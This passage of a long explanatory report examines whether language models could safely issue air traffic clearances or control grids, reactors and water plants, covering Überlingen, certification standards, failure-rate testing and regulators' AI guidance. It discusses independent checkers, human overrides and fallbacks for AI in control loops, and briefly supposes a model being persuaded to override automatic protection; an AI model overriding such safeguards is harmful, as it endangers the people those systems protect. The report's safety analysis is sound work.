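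An operator therefore couldn't justify using an error-prone model by arguing that TCAS would catch its mistakes. But a checker that blocks clearances before transmission would be part of normal control, so the operator could presumably count on it, though only with evidence that it works. The existing safety nets would have to remain as an extra layer.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had working TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs what happened.

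Zurich was controlling both aircraft, which were at flight level 360 on crossing paths. A controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed the visual conflict alert from the screen. The controller didn't know this. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service, and a delayed Airbus was taking up much of his attention.

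| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
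| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending on TCAS, but the controller doesn't take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb |

In the Tupolev, a pilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot repeated this shortly before the collision, but the plane kept descending. The Boeing's pilots were also descending, because they had correctly followed their own TCAS instruction.

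The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed at level 360, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would very probably have missed each other. So either the controller's late instruction or TCAS would probably have prevented the accident on its own. Multiplying failure rates doesn't account for this kind of accident, in which one safeguard stops another from working.

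### Which instruction prevails

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as immediate causes. It also blamed unclear rules. The wording of the Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's regulations prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS.

Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. International rules now explicitly require this, but crews may still not comply. In a later incident investigated by the Swiss authorities, one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to following the controller. The two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

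With a model in the control loop, the order of priority would have to cover more layers. TCAS should take priority over any clearance from the ground, and the checker should take priority over the model. It is less obvious whether a controller should be able to override the checker. Banning overrides would be dangerous when the checker had bad data, but if overriding were easy, controllers would come to dismiss the checker like any other warning. Perhaps the system could require controllers to give a reason and view the predicted flight paths before overriding it, if there was time.

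The ground system also has to detect that TCAS has intervened. Controllers must stop giving instructions to an aircraft once its crew report that they are following TCAS. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported this 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction to descend, and transmissions overlapped. A model that missed such a report could keep issuing contrary clearances, and a checker that assumed both aircraft were following their clearances might approve them. The BFU recommended developing a signal that would automatically send TCAS instructions to the ground. A model would need that signal even more than a controller does, because it could issue the next clearance within a second or two.

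### When the whole system fails

A checker, a backup and a model may all stop working at once if they depend on the same network. On 13 November 2026, a fault in the FAA's telecommunications network made radar and radio unreliable at 17 of the agency's 22 en route centres and at several approach facilities. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air. The FAA stopped departures nationwide, and flights didn't resume until about 8:15 p.m., according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) reported that it was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

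The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the investigation centred on a newly installed router at a radio site in Arkansas. By 16 November, the FAA had disabled the relevant function on about 60 similar routers, but it hadn't established the root cause. Officials were considering user error, an installation error and a faulty router.

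Every aircraft already in the air landed safely. Holding departures steadily reduced the number of aircraft controllers had to handle, and by shortly after 7 p.m. 827 flights had diverted, 670 of them back to their departure airports, according to Sunny K S (2026) in *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11*. The FAA also has backup radios, and Scribner cites the agency's estimate that switching to them seldom takes more than 60 seconds in a typical outage.

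A language model in charge of separation would have received the same unreliable radar data and needed the same radios to reach the pilots. A second copy of the model in another data centre wouldn't have helped with either. A useful fallback would need its own power, radios and source of aircraft positions, as well as people who could use them.

The controllers who managed the traffic on 13 November do that work every day. Suppose instead that a model normally handles 20 aircraft in a sector where a controller working alone can manage 12. When the model fails, the sector already has 8 aircraft too many, and a ground stop does not remove them. The operator could limit the sector to 12 aircraft at all times, or keep a second controller ready to take half of it. Either choice would use up much of the saving that justified the model.

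The controllers would have more time, as with an ordinary handover, if the model had followed the NATS habit of leaving traffic safe without further instructions. If it had relied on frequent small corrections instead, some of the 20 aircraft might need an instruction before anyone could restore contact.

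## Could a language model meet the safety requirements for air traffic software?

An independent checker can stop many of a model's errors, but an operator still has to show that the errors the checker misses are rare enough. Engineers call the supporting evidence and argument "assurance". Aviation authorities developed their assurance rules for radars, displays and conventional programs, and a language model that issued clearances would have to meet them too.

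Conventional software usually meets safety requirements because engineers can explain how it works and trace how they built it. Nobody tests it long enough to measure its failure rate. A language model is much harder to explain, so its supporters would have to rely more on testing, and showing that it meets the strictest failure-rate targets would take an impractical amount of testing.

### How authorities approve a change

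Under the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), a panel describes the proposed change, identifies the hazards, analyses how severe and how likely each is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and looks for ways to reduce it. The FAA uses five classes of severity.

| Class | Meaning | Example in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no effect on the service | A pilot abandons a landing, with no danger |
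| Minor | Someone has to act but has ample time | Aircraft pass closer than normal, but more than 500 feet apart |
| Major | An accident could follow without a timely response, but is never imminent | Aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart |
| Hazardous | An accident is imminent without immediate action | Aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart |
| Catastrophic | An accident kills at least one person | A fatal mid-air collision |

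Likelihood also has five bands. An effect is "frequent" if the panel expects it at least once in 1,000 operations or hours, "probable" down to once in 100,000, "remote" down to once in 10 million, and "extremely remote" down to once in a billion. Anything rarer is "extremely improbable", which means less than once in 30 years for a hazard that affects all en route traffic in the country.

The FAA rates a hazard's risk as high, medium or low based on its severity and likelihood, and doesn't allow a change with a high risk to go ahead. A hazard that could kill someone is acceptable only if it is extremely improbable. Even then, the FAA treats it as high risk if a single fault could cause it, or if one fault could disable several parts of the system together. The FAA's example of the second case is a pair of redundant computers running the same software, since both have the same bugs.

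European Union Regulation 2017/373 covers changes to air traffic services, and Britain has kept a version of it. The regulation treats people, procedures and equipment as one system. Before making a change, the provider must set criteria for showing that the system will be as safe afterwards as it was before, or justify any reduction in safety. If the national authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for its approval.

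The regulation has no general table of acceptable rates. Under an older Eurocontrol requirement, air traffic management should directly contribute to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. That limit covered all causes together, whereas the FAA assesses each hazard separately.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects documented evidence that new software behaves as intended (*AMC and GM to Part-ATM/ANS.OR*, 2019). The more the service depends on the software, the more confidence the evidence has to provide. EASA's *Development Assurance for Software or Hardware* says that the manufacturer declares the assurance level it will work to, and the air traffic provider chooses equipment whose level matches its own safety assessment.

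### One climb clearance

Suppose an operator wants software to issue climb clearances in one en route sector without a controller's approval. BAW123 is at flight level 330 and asks to climb to 370, while AEU666 is crossing at 350.

The panel would first consider what happens if the software stops working. BAW123 stays at flight level 330 and a controller takes over, which is a minor problem if there is enough time. It is worse if the software keeps working but makes a mistake, such as clearing BAW123 straight through AEU666's level or giving the climb to BAW132 instead.

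If an aircraft is cleared through an occupied level, the two aircraft could miss each other by miles, pass 300 feet apart or collide. The panel has to rate each credible outcome separately, because a less severe one may happen often enough to carry a higher risk. A fatal collision is credible here, so the catastrophic class applies and the limit is one occurrence per billion operating hours.

Not every dangerous clearance causes a collision, so the limit on dangerous clearances is less strict than the limit on collisions. Suppose 1 in 100 dangerous clearances would end in a fatal collision if nobody intervened. The software must then issue a dangerous clearance less than once in 10 million hours. At 100 clearances an hour, that is less than one in a billion clearances. In the earlier invented example, a model and a fully independent checker together let through one dangerous clearance every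 10,000 hours, which is a thousand times the limit.

The operator might want the safety assessment to count pilots who notice the danger and avoid a collision. If pilots prevented 9 in 10 of the collisions, the software could make ten times as many dangerous errors and still meet the requirement. But the operator would need evidence for that figure, and international rules limit how far it could rely on collision-avoidance systems to make up for weak control.

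The FAA's rule about single faults could matter more than the model's failure rate. If one wrong output could cause a fatal collision and nothing independent would stop it, the change is high risk however rarely the model fails. Adding a second copy of the same model wouldn't solve this, because the FAA gives that as an example of a common fault. An operator would probably need a separate checker even for an extremely good model.

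### What the software standard demands

Once the panel knows how severe a failure could be, the developer must build the software with matching rigor. The main standard for air traffic software on the ground is DO-278A in the United States and its equivalent, EUROCAE's *ED-109A* (2012), in Europe. It has six assurance levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6. AL1 is about as demanding as the level for aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic. Software that issued climb clearances on its own would probably need AL1 or a level close to it.

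These levels describe how carefully developers must work, not how often the software may fail. At the strictest level, developers must write down the software's requirements, link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code not linked to a requirement. The tests must show that each condition in each decision can affect its result. Someone other than the developer must check much of the work.

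A conventional program might be required to "never clear an aircraft to within 1,000 feet of another that will pass within 5 miles". A programmer writes this as a comparison, and a reviewer can point to the line of code that makes it. Testers try gaps of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 feet. The reviewer can see from the code why the program will treat a gap of 950 feet like one of 900, so nobody has to run it for thousands of years.

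A language model strains these demands in four ways.

**Complete requirements.** The rules for a climb are long but can be listed in full, unlike the things a pilot might say in reply. A model is attractive partly because it can respond to things nobody listed. In a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) acknowledged that developers may struggle to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, the method they use for conventional systems. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center went further in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), calling the requirement-driven framework "unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems".

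Traceability is a problem because a large model contains billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can identify the ones that keep BAW123 below AEU666. The usual measures of test coverage also show almost nothing about which clearances the model will issue. The program that runs a model repeats much the same calculations for every input, so testing it on a few sentences may exercise nearly all of its code.

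**Predictable behaviour.** Language models often choose their words partly at random. An operator can switch this off, but small differences in the order of a computer's calculations can still change an answer. With fixed hardware and settings, a model can be made to give the same output for the same input, but this only makes its behaviour predictable for inputs that testers have tried. The model may behave differently if a pilot says "request higher" instead of "request climb", and engineers can't find out by reading the code.

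An authority approves a particular version of a piece of software. The European standards body CEN (2013) requires developers at the highest software assurance level to control the exact executable program, not just the source code. A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers can replace it or change its settings, and the operator might not notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's behaviour enough that the company started withdrawing the update within days.

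An operator can solve the last problem by running a fixed model on its own machines, either a downloaded open-weight model or a frozen copy required by contract. But if approval takes three years, controllers would be working with a system several generations old, and replacing it would mean repeating much of the approval work.

The other three problems are harder to solve. An operator could avoid them by giving the model a job where mistakes matter less, such as summarising the previous day's delays, and leaving the clearance to conventional software.

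### 3,400 years without a failure

If nobody can explain why a model is safe, perhaps an operator could show it by running the model until the numbers were convincing. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than λ, the operator must test for long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. That takes T = −ln(0.05)/λ hours, or about 3/λ. The system therefore has to run without a failure for about three times the target interval between failures.

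| Target: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The target for dangerous climb clearances was one per 10 million hours. To demonstrate this, one system would have to run for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a failure. If it failed once, the total would rise to about 47 million hours. If the developer fixed the fault, the corrected model would be a different system, and strictly the count should start again.

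Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered combining several moderately reliable programs. This can make the required reliability seem much easier to demonstrate, but only if the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption to the same standard takes as long as testing the whole system. The same difficulty applies to combining a language model with a checker.

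Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

where the integral runs over all possible failure rates. A year of perfect operation therefore justifies only an even bet on a second perfect year.

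Stronger confidence than the test provides has to come from other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. A checker that compares aircraft positions and heights can be simple enough to analyse in this way. Much less evidence of this kind is available for a language model, although better tools for interpreting a model's internal activity might eventually provide some.

The FAA warns safety panels that having no recorded events doesn't mean the likelihood is zero, because staff may not have reported incidents or the dangerous situation may not have arisen yet.

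### Simulation and parallel operation

The test would take 3,400 years with one system running in real time. A thousand simulators would need less than three and a half years, or about four months if each ran ten times faster than real traffic. The test would cover about 3 billion clearances. At an assumed cost of one cent each, it would cost $30 million, about 3% of the FAA's $875 million contract for SMART and its data system. Computing was far scarcer when Butler and Finelli wrote in 1993, so the number of hours is a weaker obstacle now.

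A harder problem is that the simulator may leave out faults that occur in real operation. Suppose it omits a kind of radar fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the model mishandles that fault 1 time in 100. The model will then fail once in a million hours, ten times the permitted rate. Thirty million hours in the simulator without a failure would not reveal this, because the fault never occurs there.

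Carvell and colleagues show what checking a simulator involves. They replayed trainees' instructions from three NATS exercises and compared the resulting flight paths with those from the training college's simulator. The average sideways error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles, depending on the exercise, and the average height error was under 40 feet. Between 92 and 100 percent of the aircraft stayed within half the separation standard of their positions in the college's simulator, and the researchers checked the others by hand. This is good agreement for an exam, but the test compared one simulator with another, and an operator seeking approval would also need to compare the simulator with real flights.

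Simulation can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen. Suppose a severe storm coincides with a failed radio frequency once in 10,000 hours. If the model handles 3,000 simulated cases without a failure, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. The combination would then cause less than one failure in 10 million hours.

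With 20 kinds of rare situation, each could account for only a twentieth of the permitted failures, so each would need about 60,000 cases, or 1.2 million in total, which is still manageable. But the method doesn't shorten the test for ordinary traffic, and it covers only the situations on the list. It also needs a reliable way to mark the results, because no instructor could check a million cases for clearances that kept aircraft apart only by luck. Replaying each case with late pilot responses and slower climbs would partly solve this.

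Parallel operation, also called shadow operation, avoids some of these problems by using real traffic. The model receives live radar and radio and proposes clearances, but the controllers directing the traffic don't see its proposals. Running it in 100 sectors for a year would accumulate about 877,000 hours. If none of its proposals in that time were dangerous, the trial would support a claim of no more than about one dangerous proposal per 290,000 hours, which is still 34 times the target rate.

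Running the model in parallel with a human controller exposes it to faults and accents that no simulator designer thought of. However, this can test only individual decisions, not whether a long series of them works, because the aircraft follow the controller's instructions and not the model's. If the model would have held BAW123 at flight level 340 but the controller turned AEU666 instead, a minute later the model faces traffic that its own plan would not have produced.

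At some point, the operator would have to let a few of the model's clearances reach aircraft. The FAA requires monitoring after a change, and tells panels to track less severe warning signs instead of waiting for the worst outcome. For climb clearances, these signs might include how many the checker blocks or pilots question. The FAA notes that monitoring new separation standards may take several years, and a language model that changed twice a year would always change again before monitoring that long was finished.

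### Where the rules for AI stand

Regulators accept that the existing standards don't fit learned systems well and have been writing additional ones. EASA, the furthest ahead of the authorities considered here, sorts AI into four levels by how much of the work a person still does.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What this could mean for a climb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Records how fast aircraft climb, for later study |
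| 1 | Helps a person who makes the decision | Drafts a clearance for the controller to approve |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight | Sends the clearance while a controller watches |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Runs the sector and calls someone if it needs help |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, but only for systems that use supervised or unsupervised machine learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later. A language model that drafted clearances would therefore fall outside the current proposal because of the technology it uses, even though the proposal covers its level.

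The proposal is also generic. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA did not list this second proposal among its recent work.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI for comment, adding Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning. According to a blogger's summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the 239-page draft extends to language models and cautiously allows ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their task may be. Concept papers aren't binding, but this one indicates where EASA is heading.

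EASA wants developers to show that they trained the system on suitable data and that it copes with cases it hasn't seen, rather than trace each output to a line of code. They must also define its operational domain, the conditions it is designed for. For a climb-clearance system, this might be up to 12 aircraft, working radar and no storm cells in the sector. According to mefby, EASA accepts in the draft that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to limit the uncertainty.

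The requirement to show that training data are complete and representative suits a small network trained on a known set of radar tracks. An air traffic provider can hardly show this for a general-purpose language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text that its supplier may not disclose. The provider could train the model further on its own data, but that wouldn't account for what the model had already learned. Even defining the operational domain takes work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a method for defining it because EASA gives developers no further guidance.

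Mefby also describes a possible concession in the draft that would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This partly answers the complaint that regulators count only the harm a new system might do. The concession would probably not help a model that issued clearances on its own, because its failures are the kind the concession excludes.

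EASA's conference paper suggests a more promising route. An AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. Applying this to clearances would shift most of the burden from the model to the checker. A controller's approval would be a weak form of verification, because people in experiments often miss a machine's mistakes. EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

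In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours introducing AI in steps, starting with lower-risk uses. A language model whose weights are fixed would count as having finished learning. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and does not give developers a standard they can follow to win approval. The FAA's 2026 safety manual, including its severity classes and target rates, applies to changes to the air traffic system whether or not they involve AI.

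A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has spent several years working on the missing technical standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which sets out a process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. The committee limited the planned first issue to systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. That scope would suit a camera system that spots aircraft on a runway far better than a general language model.

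The British Civil Aviation Authority based its 2024 approach to AI on general principles such as safety, transparency and accountability. These principles set goals for operators but don't specify what evidence would be enough to show that a system meets them. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss more formal assurance frameworks with the regulator, and their tests of AI agents could eventually become part of an approval process. None of these efforts yet gives operators an accepted way to certify a language model that issues clearances.

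### Licensing people and certifying machines

Supporters of delegation can fairly object that no human controller has met such a standard. British trainees on the NATS basic course take written and oral exams and complete three 30-minute simulator runs. Carvell and colleagues count 39 objectives that instructors assess in practical work. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor must judge whether errors were isolated slips or signs of poor technique.

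Purely as a statistical test, this is very weak. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a dangerous error shows only that the trainee makes fewer than two an hour. Trainees go on to advanced courses and supervised work with real traffic, but even a whole career is too short to show that a controller meets the target for software. A controller who works 1,200 hours a year for 30 years without a dangerous error has shown a rate below about one in 12,000 hours, and the target is more than 800 times lower.

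Examiners can accept so little evidence from trainee controllers because aviation has long experience of how people fail, but no comparable experience of language models. A trainee who explains why BAW123 should level off at flight level 340 will probably apply the same reasoning to other aircraft. Readbacks, rest breaks and second controllers guard against known human weaknesses, such as tiredness and mishearing callsigns.

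Controllers also have a collective record. If each of the FAA's roughly 11,000 certified controllers works 1,200 hours a year, together they work 30 million hours in a little over two years, and authorities can count the accidents in that time. A new model has no such record. It could build one faster than any person, because every sector would run the same software, but an update might make the old record a poor predictor of the model's safety.

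A single model controlling many sectors could fail in all of them at once, and an example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a storm affects 20 sectors, and each controller independently has a 1 percent chance of losing track of the traffic. Three or more controllers would lose track at once in about 1 storm in 1,000, and colleagues could usually help. Now suppose one model runs all 20 sectors and has a 1 percent chance of mishandling the storm in all of them. The average number of failures is the same, but all 20 sectors fail together in 1 storm in 100.

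Human controllers can also fail in similar ways, because they share training, procedures and bad rosters. At Überlingen, management had for years tolerated leaving one controller alone at night. Copies of a model would see different traffic, so they wouldn't all make the same mistake at the same moment. But they would still be more likely than controllers to fail together, which matters when the backup plan is to ask the next sector for help.

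Supporters of delegation can make a stronger argument from the European rule that a system should be as safe after a change as before. If controllers issue one dangerous clearance every 10,000 hours (an invented figure), a model would need only 30,000 failure-free hours to show that it was at least as safe. Running the model in 100 sectors at once would produce those hours in under two weeks. The 3,400-year figure comes from applying a target meant for equipment, and it isn't obvious that a model replacing a person should have to meet that target.

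It wouldn't be enough for a model to match a controller's error rate, because controllers also correct other people's mistakes. They notice a wrong readback, a pilot who climbs past the assigned level, or a bad handover from the next sector. Suppose that in 10,000 hours a controller makes one dangerous error and other people make ten. If the controller catches nine of those ten, two errors get through, including the controller's own. A model that makes half as many errors as the controller but catches only five of the ten would let through an average of 5.5. The comparison therefore has to cover everything that happens in the sector.

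An authority could combine the two approaches. Controllers qualify for particular sectors and have to retrain when they move. A model could get a similarly narrow permission, for one frozen version in one quiet sector, with an independent checker to catch its mistakes. The permission would lapse when the supplier changed the model. EASA's terms of reference for its AI rulemaking already list the regulation on controller licensing among those it concerns. But the checker would still need conventional assurance, because the model's exam results would not show whether the checker works.

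## Power grids, nuclear plants and water systems: rules and trials

Giving a model some control might be safer in a nuclear plant or a water system than in air traffic control. A reactor can shut down in seconds, and a water company can switch off a pump and supply its customers from a tank. An aircraft in flight can't stop, which is one reason it is hard to build a backup for a model that controls air traffic. The difference in risk depends on how long people have to react, whether the system has a safe state to fall back on, how far a wrong action spreads, and whether anyone can undo it.

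### Reaction times and safe states

| System | Time to react | Safe state | How far a mistake spreads | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic sector | Seconds to minutes | None for the sector as a whole | A few aircraft, then nearby sectors | Usually, until the aircraft are too close |
| Power grid | Under a second for automatic protection, minutes for operators | Partial, because cutting off customers also causes harm | Sometimes several countries | A switch, yes, but a blackout lasts hours or days |
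| Nuclear reactor | Seconds for automatic shutdown, longer for operators | Shutdown, if cooling continues | Mostly the plant, unless radiation escapes | Not once the fuel has melted |
| Water treatment | Minutes to hours | Stop treatment and use stored water | Everyone the plant supplies | A setting, yes, but not after people drink the water |

Of these three systems, the power grid is the most like air traffic control. Supply and demand must match from second to second, and when one line fails, its power immediately shifts to others. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. Nobody can review a model's advice in that time, so grids rely on relays, simple devices that disconnect equipment when voltage or current passes a limit.

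Operators work on a longer timescale, keeping the grid ready for the next failure. Suppose two parallel lines carry 300 megawatts each and can carry 500 each. If one fails, the other has to carry all 600, so the operator must reduce the total to 500 in advance. Air traffic controllers do the same when they ensure separation between aircraft instead of merely maintaining it. A model that used only the present load would calculate that both lines were at 60 percent of capacity and would not flag a problem.

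Grid operators already have software that repeats this test for many possible failures every few minutes. It would be a good independent check on a language model if its data were right. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed silently, and for more than an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy. The regional coordinator's analysis software was also not working for part of the afternoon. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

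A reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces more than 30 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, then melted down because the tsunami had disabled their cooling.

Nuclear plant designers generally try to ensure that operators don't have to act in the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident. That would leave time to check a model's advice against other instruments. But people can override automatic protection, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Emergency cooling started by itself, and operators who had misread the state of the reactor reduced it. A model with the power to override such protection could make the same mistake, or an operator could persuade it to make one.

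Water treatment usually allows the most time to correct an error. In February 2021, someone raised the sodium hydroxide setting at a plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and reversed the change at once, and officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. They blamed a hacker, though a former city manager later suggested that an employee had made a mistake.

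The GPT-4o agent that took 55 seconds between checks was slow for air traffic and would be useless in a sudden grid failure, but it would be fast enough for most water treatment. Because water treatment is slow, though, a small dosing error may go unnoticed until people fall ill.

### What models do now

The known uses of language models in these sectors mostly involve finding and summarising text. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California has installed Neutron, a generative AI tool from the startup Atomic Canyon that searches technical documents and regulations. In 2025, California's grid operator planned to pilot Genie, generative AI software that analyses reports of equipment outages. One industry commentator's impression, published by Professional Security in December 2025, was that AI adoption in critical infrastructure was limited, with some organisations piloting language-model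 assistants for engineering and operations.

There seems to be no public example of a language model controlling a commercial reactor, a national grid or a city's water treatment. Researchers have connected models to grid simulators, often with conventional software checking each proposed action. These experiments can show that a model solves prepared problems, as the GPT-4o agent did with aircraft, but not how it would perform over months of operation.

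A document search assistant with no connection to plant controls can still affect equipment through the person who uses it. Suppose a technician asks which valve isolates pump 2A, and the assistant retrieves the procedure for pump 2B. If the technician follows it without checking the valve's label, they will close the wrong valve.

The best-known example of AI moving from advice to action in industrial control is older and involves no language model. In 2016, DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. Google reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. By 2018, a newer version was applying the settings itself:

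1. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system chose the most efficient combination that satisfied its safety limits, discarding those it was unsure about.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the choice against separate limits before applying it.

Operators could take over the data-centre cooling system at any time, and conventional rules were available as a backup. Energy savings from the automatic version rose from about 12 percent to 30 percent over nine months. These figures measure efficiency, not safety, and a cooling fault in a data centre is much less likely to kill anyone than a fault in a reactor. But the design resembles the combination of model, checker and backup that air traffic control still lacks. It is easier to use for cooling because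 temperatures change slowly and the limits are a short list of numbers.

### CISA's guidance

The clearest official advice on language models comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

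The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

This is weaker than a ban because the sentence appears in a table of risks, "almost certainly" allows exceptions, and the guidance is voluntary. CISA defines safety as physical safety but doesn't define a safety decision. Closing a valve to prevent an explosion clearly counts as one, but choosing which pump to run overnight to save electricity probably doesn't, unless the choice could empty a tank that firefighters might need.

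CISA also recommends more generally that operators "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that operators may rely too much on AI and lose their manual skills, so it doesn't assume that a person in the loop will catch every mistake.

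The most useful recommendations concern system design. Operators should send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A model that receives a copy of a water plant's readings but has no return connection can't open a valve, even if its answer is wrong or someone tries to make it do so. Where AI does run a process, the operator needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and a threshold for doing so.

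CISA says predictive machine-learning models are typically used in the layers close to physical equipment, and language models in business systems, perhaps on exported data. It comes close to excluding AI from safety decisions and to limiting it to advice in most other matters. Most of its reasons are not specific to electricity or water, so they would apply to air traffic control too.

NIST, the American standards institute, is working on more detailed guidance. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* announced a plan for a critical infrastructure profile of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The profile would cover sectors including energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Sheh and Stanley list critical infrastructure's strict requirements as deterministic behaviour, explainability,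 graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

A language model on its own would struggle with the first two, while the last two depend more on the surrounding system. For instance, if a grid assistant stops responding, the operator's usual displays should keep working, and nothing should switch a line because the assistant failed. The concept note doesn't set thresholds an operator could use to judge whether a particular model is acceptable.

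### Nuclear regulators

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) puts an AI that helps design a safety system in a different category from one that runs a protection algorithm. Both could cause serious harm, but engineers have time to verify a design before anyone builds it.

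The paper also shows how a seemingly harmless use of AI can raise the risk. An AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected stops, each of which forces the reactor to shut down. The AI never acts on the reactor directly, but its advice means the reactor's protection has to act more often.

The regulators write that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety. Models have improved greatly since September 2024, but a more capable model doesn't by itself solve this problem. The regulators mainly suggest using simpler, independent systems to limit what the AI can do. The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and the regulators accept that operators may be able to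 justify using AI where its failure would be tolerable.

On a web page last reviewed in November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The assessment found the existing framework "generally sufficient" for AI. The page now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, including ordinary text analysis, so the term doesn't mean the NRC has approved superhuman systems for reactors.

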